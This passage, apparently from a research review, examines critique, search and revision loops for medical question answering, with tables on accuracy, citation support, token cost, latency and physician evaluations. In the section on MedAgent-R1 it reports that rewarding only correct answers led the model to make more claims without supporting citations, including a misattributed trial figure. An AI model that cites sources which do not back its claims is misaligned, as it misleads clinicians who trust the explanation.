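The training texts could also teach a model to begin with a wrong answer or to revise every answer it writes. Each text contains a mistake, and the training formula, as printed, makes the model more likely to produce the mistake as well as the correction. The team tried mixing in ordinary correct answers, but scores were generally highest without them. Final accuracy alone does not measure how many correct first answers the model changed to wrong ones.

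### Training a model to search and cite

HuatuoGPT-o1, Med-REFL and MedReflect work without retrieval, while Search-R1 trains models to use a search engine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the model learns when to search, what to search for and how often. The model writes some reasoning and a query, reads the results, and continues, searching up to five times before it answers. Training compares several attempts at the same question and makes the more successful ones more likely.

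Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuarkMedSearch* that leading models can answer many medical questions from memory, which weakens the training signal for search. For their Chinese-language search agent, they therefore wrote questions about rare diseases and little-known drugs. They extended each question until it took more than ten steps to solve and a strong model could no longer answer it without tools.

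In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 examples of searching, citing and answering, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%.

In one example, a model correctly recommends a heart drug, but its explanation puts the reduction in events at 38%, a figure from memory, while the trial it cites found 14%. A doctor who trusted the explanation might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative.

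Their remedy is a reward that depends on both the answer and its citations:

reward = A × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1L

- **A** is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
- **G** is 1 if every claim has an entailment score above 0.7 from a passage it cites, and 0 otherwise.
- **F** is the average entailment score when G is 1, and −0.5 when G is 0.
- **V** is the share of searches that returned relevant results.
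- **L** is the number of searches divided by the maximum allowed.

Suppose an answer makes three claims with entailment scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Leaving aside V and L, it earns 1.45 if it is correct and 0.45 if it is wrong. If one claim instead scores 0.20, a correct answer earns −0.25. This reward requires support for every claim, whereas Self-MedRAG accepts a rationale when 70% of its claims have support.

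The table gives average accuracy on four medical tests and the results of a citation check on 800 questions. GPT-5.5 judged the citations, and physicians largely agreed with it (Cohen's kappa 0.82). All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 59.4% | 17.7% |
| Self-RAG | 67.3% | 12.5% |
| i-MedRAG | 68.2% | 13.8% |
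| Search-R1 | 72.3% | 25.2% |
| MedAgent-R1, fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| MedAgent-R1, reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| MedAgent-R1, full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% |

The full reward cut unsupported claims to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. The rate of unsupported claims was 12.8% when the team kept F but rewarded correct answers regardless of G, and 28.5% when they removed both F and G.

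The team also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the full model but only 5 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, which had evidently answered mostly from memory. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-5.5, the full reward raised the safety score from 51.3 to 64.5, while the accuracy score barely changed (65.8 to 66.5).

After training, MedAgent-R1 needs no separate critic. It runs its searches, then writes a supported answer in one pass. The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, but the team did not test it on models of 70 billion parameters or more.

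### Does an external loop still help a reasoning model?

Current reasoning models already check their work and backtrack before they answer, and many also search as they reason. Lin and colleagues describe long-range planning and tool use as central to the design of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An external loop may therefore repeat work the model has already done.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on 862 medical questions, chosen because fewer than half of the models they tried could answer them. One of the external methods, MDAgents, has several copies of a model discuss the case in different roles.

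| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with AFlow, an automatically designed series of calls | 29.8% |
| o3-mini alone | 27.8% |
| o3-mini with a chain-of-thought prompt | 32.7% |
| o3-mini with several personas | 34.1% |
| o3-mini with MDAgents | 35.1% |

Without help, o3-mini performed almost as well as GPT-4o did with an external system. Discussion through MDAgents raised o3-mini's score by 7.3 points, only 2.4 more than the 4.9-point gain from a simple instruction to reason step by step.

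The choice of questions may also have favoured the external methods. If questions counted as hard partly because o3-mini had answered them wrongly, some of those mistakes were due to chance, and almost any second attempt would score higher. MDAgents also relies on discussion, so its result is a poor guide to how a loop that searches for evidence would perform.

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek-R1 in *Rethinking LLM Verification*. The model first reasons about all four options without choosing one. It then uses that reasoning, in separate calls, to label each option true, false or unknown. If any option is unknown, the program looks up definitions in SNOMED CT, a standard collection of clinical terms, and the model labels all the options again.

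On 1,000 MedReason questions, the second pass raised the share of correct labels from 92.0% to 96.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 91.1% to 93.4% for DeepSeek-R1. On MedQA, the gains were 1.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1. In a control with GPT-5.5 and 100 questions, a second pass without the definitions corrected only one of 400 labels. The team concluded that the definitions, not the extra pass, caused most of the improvement.

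The published counts cast doubt on this conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 labelled only 14 MedReason options unknown, so the second pass should have covered at most 14 questions, or 56 labels. But a gain of 2.3 points means about 92 more correct labels. Either the program also relabelled other questions, or one of the figures is wrong.

The prompts for the two passes differ too. In the first pass, the model judges one option at a time. The printed prompt for the second pass tells it to compare all the options and mark exactly one as true, which could correct many labels without any definitions. The experiment also doesn't include GPT-5.5's score when it simply answers the multiple-choice question, so it cannot show an advantage over ordinary use.

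Vladika and colleagues compared claim checking with Self-Refine on models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent reasoning model. But both methods started with answers from a separate retrieval system, so the small gains do not show how much either method would improve the answers of a model that had done its own searching.

The missing experiment would test a 2026 reasoning model with access to search on clinical questions, with and without an external round of critique and revision. Without that round, the model would get the same number of tokens and searches and could use them however it chose. The researchers would also need to report how many wrong answers the extra round corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

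## When to stop, and what the extra steps cost

A revision loop needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping too early can leave errors that another round would fix, but each extra round uses more tokens and time and can make a correct answer wrong.

### Stopping rules

| The loop stops when | Example | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is satisfied | The GPT-4o loop of Zhan and colleagues | The critic accepts a wrong draft |
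| The support score passes a threshold | Self-MedRAG | Some claims can never find support |
| The evidence seems sufficient | PubMed Reasoner, while reading articles | The model misjudges what it has read |
| Nothing improves any more | PubMed Reasoner, while refining its query | A bad result can be stable too |
| A fixed limit is reached | Most systems, as a backstop | Hard questions stop too soon |

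A critic's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, both models used the fewest reviews on PubMedQA, the test where they were least accurate.

The Self-MedRAG algorithm, as published by Ryan and colleagues, has no limit on rounds. If two of a rationale's five claims are details of the patient's case, its score cannot exceed 60%. The threshold is 70%, so the program searches forever unless the model happens to drop those claims. Each failed round also adds text to the query and the history, so the prompts grow. The published results stop at three rounds, so the team probably used a limit that the published algorithm omits.

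PubMed Reasoner can stop when it finds the evidence sufficient, when it reaches 20 articles, or when it uses up a token budget. Zhang and colleagues set that budget to infinity for their tests. They present the ablation, which replaced selected passages with 20 abstracts, as a test of early stopping. A version with short summaries of the articles did even worse, at 64.12%. But both versions changed the form of the evidence as well as the amount. A direct test would extract passages from all 20 articles and compare the result with stopping early.

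A loop can also require several high scores in a row before it stops. In *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 writes a treatment plan, scores it, and writes a new one with its best earlier plans in view. The loop stops after three consecutive scores of at least 98, or after ten rounds, and returns the highest-scoring of the last three plans. A critic that wrongly passed 20% of bad plans would pass three in a row only 0.8% of the time if its errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be independent here because the same model writes and scores every plan. The rule also requires at least three rounds even when the first plan is already good.

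### Accuracy by round

Most of the benefit of extra rounds comes from the second round. The table also includes two systems from 2026. MedVRAG searches images of journal pages, which keeps tables and figures intact. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it with Qwen2.5-VL-32B in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*. *MedAstra* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents directly from speech.

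| System | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Self-MedRAG, MedQA | 79.3% to 86.1% | Slight loss |
| Self-MedRAG, PubMedQA | 69.8% to 83.3% | About no change |
| MedAstra | +2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| MedVRAG, MedQA | Fixed 7.6% of the remaining errors | Fixed 2.5% |

The Self-MedRAG gains are uncertain because they do not match the paper's final scores, but the pattern is plausible. Early rounds fix the easiest errors, so later rounds fix a smaller share of those that remain, while there are more correct answers to spoil. At 86% accuracy, a round that fixes 5% of the errors adds 0.7 percentage points. If it also spoils 1% of the correct answers, it loses 0.86 points, for a net drop of 0.16.

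In a loop that searches again, later queries can also drift off topic. Chen and colleagues assigned each of MedVRAG's remaining MedQA errors to one main cause, and attributed about 15% of them to a rewritten query that had drifted.

Unaided self-critique levels off even sooner. GPT-4o accepted most of its drafts at the first review, so later rounds had little to change. *RAR²* (2025), which describes a medical system that uses its own written reasoning to search, reports that repeating the process produced a gain of at most about 2% on two medical tests, MedQA and Medbullets.

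### What PubMed Reasoner spends

Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, model calls and searches for PubMed Reasoner and three alternatives. One of these, the self-reflection agent, searches again when claims are unsupported. The second test is MMLU Clinical Knowledge. The paper reports token use as a multiple of that for a direct answer, and the table shows the equivalent totals per question.

| Test and method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Model calls | Searches | Accuracy |
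|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PubMedQA** | | | | | |
| Direct answer | 543 | 145 | 1 | 0 | 75.20% |
| Plain RAG | 890 | 348 | 2 | 1 | 73.28% |
| Self-reflection agent | 122,254 | 1,971 | 13.08 | 3.52 | 77.12% |
| PubMed Reasoner | 52,778 | 1,836 | 7.61 | 2.49 | 78.32% |
| **MMLU Clinical Knowledge** | | | | | |
| Direct answer | 90 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 60.64% |
| Plain RAG | 361 | 302 | 2 | 1 | 58.26% |
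| Self-reflection agent | 172,767 | 2,402 | 14.61 | 4.77 | 60.79% |
| PubMed Reasoner | 99,107 | 2,452 | 10.72 | 3.59 | 63.21% |

On PubMedQA, the self-reflection agent uses 225 times as many input tokens as answering directly, and PubMed Reasoner uses 97 times as many. Almost all of the extra tokens are input. PubMed Reasoner produces only about 13 times as much output as answering directly.

PubMed Reasoner's advantage over the self-reflection agent is clearer in efficiency than in accuracy. It uses 57% fewer input tokens and 42% fewer calls, while its accuracy lead of 1.2 points amounts to six questions out of 500. The paper's text also reports 41% fewer searches, but the figures in its table work out to 29%.

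The token counts for plain RAG look too low. On the clinical knowledge test, plain RAG used 361 input tokens over two calls, including the instructions for both, which leaves room for one short abstract at most. Either this baseline received very little evidence or the count omits some of it, so its poor accuracy does not show that a single search is useless.

One percentage point is one more correct answer per 100 questions. The price of that answer is therefore

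cost per additional correct answer = extra cost per question ÷ gain in accuracy

Prices differ between models and change often, so the last column of the next table uses illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Test and method | Gain over a direct answer | Extra input tokens per additional correct answer | Illustrative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, self-reflection agent | 1.92 points | 6.3 million | $13.63 |
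| PubMedQA, PubMed Reasoner | 3.12 points | 1.7 million | $3.89 |
| Clinical knowledge, self-reflection agent | 0.15 points | 115 million | $246 |
| Clinical knowledge, PubMed Reasoner | 2.57 points | 3.9 million | $8.62 |

A few dollars would be a low price for preventing a wrong clinical answer, but the true cost could be several times higher or lower because the gains are small and the direct score on PubMedQA comes from a public leaderboard. The gain of 0.15 points is about one answer in 670 questions, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The $246 figure therefore mainly reflects how little the self-reflection agent improved the score on that test.

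The money could instead pay for many direct answers, with the program taking a vote among them. At the same assumed prices, one run of PubMed Reasoner on a PubMedQA question costs as much as 49 direct answers, and one run of the self-reflection agent costs as much as 104. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach, and unlike PubMed Reasoner, a vote would not supply citations.

### Ensemble refinement and the plain vote

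Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement, which uses 11 drafts and 33 refinements, shows what a model can do with its own drafts when the amount of compute matters little. An early version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), reports scores for ensemble refinement, a single answer, and self-consistency with 11 samples. The prompt for the single answer had five worked examples and no step-by-step reasoning. The last six rows are medical subjects from MMLU.

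| Test | One answer | Self-consistency, 11 calls | Ensemble refinement, 44 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Medical genetics | 90.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Anatomy | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| College biology | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
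| College medicine | 80.9% | 81.5% | 83.2% |

Ensemble refinement beat self-consistency on eight of the nine tests. It answered 22 more questions correctly on MedQA and about 33 more on MedMCQA, but only 11 more across the six MMLU subjects combined, where it trailed by three in professional medicine.

On PubMedQA, both compute-heavy methods scored lower than a single answer, probably because of the prompt. With a prompt that the team chose on separate development questions, a single run scored 79.8%, so improving the prompt helped more than adding 33 refinements.

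The comparison also favours ensemble refinement, which uses four times as many calls. Its 33 refinement calls are longer too, because each includes all 11 drafts. At 300 tokens per draft, that adds about 109,000 input tokens (33 × 11 × 300). A fair test would at least have included a vote among 44 independent answers, which the paper does not report.

A larger vote might not have helped much, since the gains from voting also level off. *O1 Replication Journey* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B more and more tokens per MedQA question. Accuracy peaked at 80.44%, then fell to 79.81%, a difference of about eight questions.

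### The same budget without critique

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on 150 problems from each of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Mirzaei compared each method with a vote that used the same total number of tokens, counting the tokens in the method's critiques. Most medical experiments lack this comparison. No method had access to the correct answers.

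Self-Refine ran for three rounds and wrote about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer.

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

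Three rounds of critique left accuracy unchanged in five of the six rows. In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method was reliably better than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Only two of those ten differences remain significant after a stricter correction for running 36 tests. But the method scored lower than the vote in all 18 comparisons where a model rewrote its answer in every round or chose among its own answers.

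Mirzaei also tested judging separately. A model wrote eight answers and picked the one it judged best, and this choice was compared with the most common of the eight. On MATH-500, the 3B model's choices were right 52.0% of the time and the most common answer 69.3%. With the 7B model the gap was 1.3 points, which could be chance. Larger models may therefore be able to use their own drafts, as Med-PaLM 2 seems to do in ensemble refinement.

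One method, Reflexion, used the model's rating of its own answer to determine whether to retry. The 1.5B model rated its answers correct on all 300 problems, so it never retried. A developer who looked only at such a system's accuracy might not notice that its loop had never run.

The experiment tested small models on mathematics problems with short answers. Clinical advice is harder to vote on, because two good treatment plans rarely match word for word. The experiment also does not cover evidence-based critique, which can supply facts that the model never learned. A fair test would compare a loop that uses retrieval with a vote among several answers, each generated with the retrieved documents in the prompt. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues report that comparison.

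Mirzaei's main results count only the tokens a model generates. Critique would look worse if they also counted input tokens, which make up nearly all of PubMed Reasoner's token use.

A weaker comparison supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that a vote among 64 samples raised Qwen3-8B's average from 50.0 to 52.2, while one round of self-reflection left it at 50.1. The two methods used unequal amounts of compute, and 64 samples is a lot for a gain of 2.2 points.

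A developer could also spend the budget on a better model. TheraAgent raised DeepSeek-R1's score on 1,241 treatment questions from HealthBench from 42.94 to 48.94, but ten rounds cost 64 times as much as a single call to DeepSeek-R1. One call to Claude 4 Sonnet cost six times as much as that single call and scored 44.28. The loop improved the score more than switching models did, at up to ten times the price. But these models are from 2025, and later ones have gained far more than six points on the full benchmark.

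An extra step can also lower the score. In an ablation, TheraAgent's HealthBench score fell from 52.36 to 45.96 when Li and colleagues gave its critic retrieved guidelines. They suspect that guidelines from one region did not fit questions from around the world, and they switched retrieval off for the main HealthBench test.

### Delay in seconds

The samples in a vote can run at the same time, so 11 of them take little longer than one if enough hardware is available. The steps of a loop have to run one after another. If every call takes 12 seconds, a vote takes about 12 seconds and a loop of draft, queries, critique and revision takes 48, plus search time.

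One round of MedVRAG took 15.9 seconds on four A100 graphics processors, and three rounds took 47.8. Most of that time went to the model's reasoning. Filtering the pages took another 3.8 seconds per round, and the search took less than 0.03 seconds. Of the questions, 61.4% needed only one round, 24.8% needed two and 13.8% needed three, so the average was about 24 seconds per question. The extra rounds added 1.5 points to average accuracy across four tests, and carrying notes from one round to the next added another 1.0. These figures come from a single run.

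Chen and colleagues calculate that a limit of two rounds would keep about 75% of the corrections and reduce the longest wait from 47.8 to 31.7 seconds.

TheraAgent is much slower than a single call to DeepSeek-R1, which took 30.6 seconds. Three rounds took 332.6 seconds and ten took 753.5, or more than 12 minutes. Token use grew faster than the number of rounds, from 13,445 tokens for three rounds to 87,005 for ten, probably because later prompts include earlier plans and their scores. These figures are averages over just three cases. A 12-minute wait may be acceptable for a plan that a doctor will read later, but not for a conversation with a patient.

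Even steps before any critique take time. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) ran the medical model LLaMA-Med42 on all of MedQA without retrieval. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 55.5% to 59.7%, a gain of 53 questions, but increased the running time from 95 seconds to 53 minutes. In *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), generating a trial answer to use in the search increased the delay by 30.1%, compared with 3.6% for rewriting the query.

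Stopping early saves time only if the program checks whether to stop before it generates the next answer. In MedAstra, the third round added 0.78 seconds, and a version with early stopping was 0.25 seconds faster than two full rounds. But the current code checks its threshold after writing the second answer, so the source of that saving is unclear. The paper warns that the timings come from earlier runs on unknown hardware.

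### Running the loop only on doubtful questions

A program can save more by skipping the loop than by shortening it. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) makes this point about voting: cutting five samples to two saves at most a factor of 2.5, while skipping the vote saves all of its cost. For a loop that costs L times as much as a direct answer and runs on a share g of the questions, the average cost is

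1 + gL

With L = 97, the value for PubMed Reasoner's input tokens, running the loop on one question in five reduces the average from 98 to about 20. The program keeps the full benefit only if it selects the questions that the loop would fix.

Systems usually use the model's confidence to decide when to stop. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a system that asks for a new answer only when the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. The prompt for the second attempt includes the doubts from the first. Med-Gemini uses a similar rule to decide when to search, but it measures disagreement among several answers.

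*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence identifies the medical questions that call for retrieval. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three tests, with and without five retrieved documents. The researchers evaluated confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

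| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

The model's confidence was informative where retrieval made little difference, but not on MedXpertQA, where retrieval helped most. Retrieval fixed 66 answers there and spoiled 13, but the model was no less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The best confidence threshold sent every question to retrieval. Sampling several answers did not help much, because the model often repeated the same mistake. Five ways of correcting the confidence scores raised the AUROC to 0.507 at most.

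The model was close to guessing on these questions, which have ten options, and confidence can hardly separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Stronger models' confidence should therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones better. The team tested five stronger models, asking each to rate its own confidence on 200 questions per test. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.408, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. With 200 questions, the margin of error for these AUROCs is about 0.08 either way. Qwen's confidence was somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but much less so than on MedQA, where its AUROC was 0.869.

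The researchers recommend always retrieving documents unless developers have checked the model's confidence on the kind of question it will face. The experiment covers the decision to search, and a critique loop might behave differently. The documents came from MedQA's training set, which makes the large gain on specialist questions surprising.

A program can instead sort questions by type. In *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices*, adding an initial step to classify each query reduced the average delay from 20.7 to 14.3 seconds and raised the average score from 46.5% to 47.5%. A clinical system could similarly send every question about a rare disease or a drug dose through the full loop, regardless of the model's confidence in its draft.

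## What doctors found when they judged whole systems

Exam scores don't measure whether a treatment plan is safe or useful, so the AMIE and Med-PaLM 2 teams had doctors judge complete answers. AMIE used the loop of draft, search, critique and revision to answer the heart, breast cancer and eye cases, while Med-PaLM 2 used chain of retrieval. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, tested a later version of AMIE that merges several drafts.

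| Study | Cases | Doctors for comparison | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | 204 real heart patients | 3 general cardiologists | 4 specialists in inherited heart disease |
| Palepu and colleagues | 50 synthetic breast cancer cases | 2 internal medicine trainees, 2 first-year oncology fellows, 2 attendings | 5 breast cancer specialists |
| Sevgi and colleagues | 100 written eye cases | 9 ophthalmologists, and the authors of the cases | The same 9 ophthalmologists |
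| Singhal and colleagues | 20 hospital consultation questions | Generalists and specialists | Generalists and specialists |
| Palepu, Liévin and colleagues | 100 scenarios with patient actors | 21 primary care doctors | Specialists and the actors |

Fellows are doctors training in a specialty, and attendings are fully qualified hospital specialists.

### Thorough answers and unnecessary tests

In the heart study, AMIE and the cardiologists worked only from written test reports, without a medical history or physical examination. The specialists then compared the two answers on ten points without knowing the source of either.

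| Part of the answer | Preferred AMIE | Preferred the cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 45.1% | 39.7% |
| Diagnosis | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| Need for referral | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| Further questions for the patient | 49.5% | 29.9% |
| Further tests | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| Management | 47.5% | 34.7% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. AMIE had a significant lead on the last three points in the table, on explaining whether the patient had a genetic heart disease, and on explaining the genetic test results. The team did not adjust for testing ten differences, and the lead on genetic test results was only just significant. AMIE did better at suggesting what else to ask, test and do, while the specialists rated its diagnoses and referrals about the same as the cardiologists'.

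The specialists also found clinically significant errors in more of AMIE's answers than the cardiologists' (20.6% compared with 10.8%, or 42 patients compared with 22). More of AMIE's answers included content that did not belong (29.4% compared with 15.2%). AMIE left out important content slightly less often (16.7% compared with 21.6%), but that difference could be due to chance.

About 65% of the AMIE errors that the specialists described involved potentially unnecessary care, mostly extra or repeated non-invasive tests. In one case, AMIE recommended a heart monitor that the patient had already worn. Omissions made up 92% of the cardiologists' errors, although this figure comes from comments on only about 15 answers.

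Revision loops tend to add material, which could explain AMIE's pattern of errors. But O'Sullivan and colleagues did not have the specialists rate AMIE's drafts, so the extra tests may have been there before the critique.

In the eye study, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 83.0% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the ophthalmologists. The published 95% confidence interval for AMIE, 78.7% to 87.0%, is too narrow for 100 cases. The consultants also scored 83.0% on the same cases, and their interval of 75.0% to 90.0% is more realistic for AMIE too. The true difference could therefore be several points in either direction.

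Sevgi and colleagues then had AMIE's structured answers rewritten as prose, so that the ophthalmologists could compare them with the case authors' answers without knowing which was which. More senior doctors chose AMIE's text less often. Residents chose it in 67% of pairs, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%.

Together, the three groups rated AMIE above the case authors for both investigations (88.7% received the top mark, compared with 56.0%) and treatments (82.3% compared with 54.0%). The top mark required a comprehensive set of recommendations, which favours long answers. In their written comments, however, the ophthalmologists asked for a clearer focus on the most likely diagnosis and for essential tests to be separated from those that could wait.

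The marks may also reflect more than accuracy. The ophthalmologists judged that 80.3% of the case authors' answers included the probable diagnosis, compared with 90.7% of AMIE's. But the case authors had built each case around a diagnosis they knew, so either they sometimes failed to state it clearly or the ophthalmologists marked the answers inconsistently.

### Harmful plans without invented facts

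Breast cancer specialists rated each treatment plan on 17 criteria that each had a clearly favourable answer. The table shows the share of favourable ratings for some of these criteria.

| Criterion | AMIE | Trainees | Fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard of care | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Not harmful | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Treatment before surgery | 78% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
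| Surgical plan | 91% | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Chemotherapy after surgery | 77% | 58% | 64% | 100% |
| Genetic testing | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No hallucinations | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AMIE scored significantly higher than both the trainees and the fellows on ten of the 17 criteria, including most of those about treatment. It scored lower than the attendings on all 17.

The doctors' scores are suspiciously extreme. The specialists judged no plan from a trainee or fellow harmless, and they found no fault with any attending's plan on any criterion. When three specialists rated the same AMIE plan, they agreed only modestly on whether it was harmful (Randolph's kappa 0.39). Palepu and colleagues used the attendings' answers as the standard for comparison and do not mention blinding the specialists to who wrote each plan. Because each group had only two doctors, AMIE's own scores are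 more informative than its lead over the trainees.

The specialists rated AMIE's plans as harmful 24% of the time but found hallucinations in only 3% of ratings. In at least 21% of ratings, therefore, they judged a plan harmful but found no invented facts. Guidelines could support every claim in such a plan even though the treatment or its timing was wrong for the patient, so a critic that checks claims could miss the harm.

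Palepu and colleagues also point out that the plans named broad types of chemotherapy without doses or schedules and did not give the length of radiotherapy. A doctor could not have carried them out as written.

The Med-PaLM 2 pilot also could not establish whose answers were safest, because the sources differed by only one or two answers. Specialists considered 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 written by generalists and 18 written by specialists. Eleven generalists also rated the answers. Sixteen of the model's answers were considered harmless by at least 80% of these raters, compared with 17 written by generalists and 15 written by specialists.

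The specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer to a generalist's on 13 of the 20 questions (65%). If they had no real preference, they would choose the model at least 13 times in about 13% of such experiments. The generalists had no clear preference between the model's answers and a generalist's. Both groups preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

### Doctors revising their own answers

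AMIE's answers can also serve as a second opinion for a doctor. Two months after writing their first answers, the cardiologists received the test reports again, together with their own answers and AMIE's, and could revise what they had written. They changed 195 of 204 answers.

The specialists preferred the revised answer for 130 patients (63.7%) and the original for seven (3.4%). The rest were ties. Management improved most. The specialists preferred the revised version of it in 55.8% of cases and the original in 1.5%, compared with 22.0% and 2.4% for diagnosis. The cardiologists' additions included newer drugs for rare diseases and advice on screening relatives.

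One patient was a 69-year-old with mild thickening of the wall between the heart's lower chambers and a partial obstruction of blood flow. The cardiologist thought an inherited heart disease was unlikely and did not recommend a referral. AMIE gave a suspected diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and recommended referral to a specialist centre. The specialists agreed with AMIE.

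The cardiologists seem to have ignored most of AMIE's mistakes, since AMIE made significant errors for 42 patients but only seven revised answers were worse than the originals. Some errors may still have ended up in the revised answers, because an answer can be better overall and contain a new mistake.

The ophthalmologists saw AMIE's answer after giving their own. They changed their list of diagnoses in 32.3% of cases and their plan in 38.2%. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis in first place changed as follows:

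| Grade | Before seeing AMIE's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents gained nothing because they still practise general ophthalmology, while many fellows and consultants work in narrower fields. After seeing AMIE's answer, all three doctors assigned to a case agreed on the first diagnosis 77% of the time, up from 66%. Doctors who read the same wrong suggestion can make the same mistake, so more agreement is not always an improvement. One ophthalmologist wrote, "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

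Neither study included doctors who revised their answers without AMIE, so neither can show how much of the improvement came from AMIE. Doctors may add a forgotten test simply because they look at a case again, especially after two months. Sevgi and colleagues also suspect that some ophthalmologists had intended the added steps from the start and wrote them down only after seeing a longer plan.

### Merging drafts instead of writing a critique

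The disease-management study used a different procedure for its treatment plans. The model writes up to five queries and searches a collection of 627 guidelines. On average, six complete guidelines fit into the space reserved for them in the prompt. The model then writes four plans and merges them into one:

```
queries   = model(patient record)            # up to five
documents = search(queries)                  # about six guidelines
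drafts    = four runs of model(patient record, documents)
plan      = model(patient record, documents, drafts)
```

This takes six calls if one call writes all the queries. The model compares the drafts while merging them, as in Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement, and doesn't write a separate critique. The final prompt also includes the guidelines, so the model can check a recommendation against its source while writing the final plan. The revision prompts in the earlier oncology and eye studies omitted the search results.

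A separate part of the system talks to the patient. It plans each reply, drafts it and revises it against a list of quality criteria within a few seconds. The system prepares the treatment plan in the background, which may take up to a minute, so that it is ready when needed.

In the test, trained actors played patients over three text-chat visits about two days apart. Each actor went through a scenario once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, without being told which was which. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior to the doctors', meaning it was not worse by more than a set margin. They rated AMIE higher for the precision of its treatments and tests and for its use of guidelines.

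The conditions suited AMIE in two ways. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues based the scenarios on British guidance from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, and this favours a system that can read whole guidelines in seconds. The consultations also took place by text chat, which doctors do not usually use to examine patients.

AMIE has since talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a version based on Gemini 2.5 that took patients' histories before their urgent care appointments. No conversation had to stop for safety reasons, and the patients' attitudes towards AI became more positive. AMIE also wrote management plans for the researchers to assess, but neither the patients nor their doctors received them, so the study could not test whether the plans improved care.

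Sevgi and colleagues cite a study of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when they had access to a language model's support. That result concerns AI assistance in general and does not isolate the effect of a critique.

### How much did the loop add?

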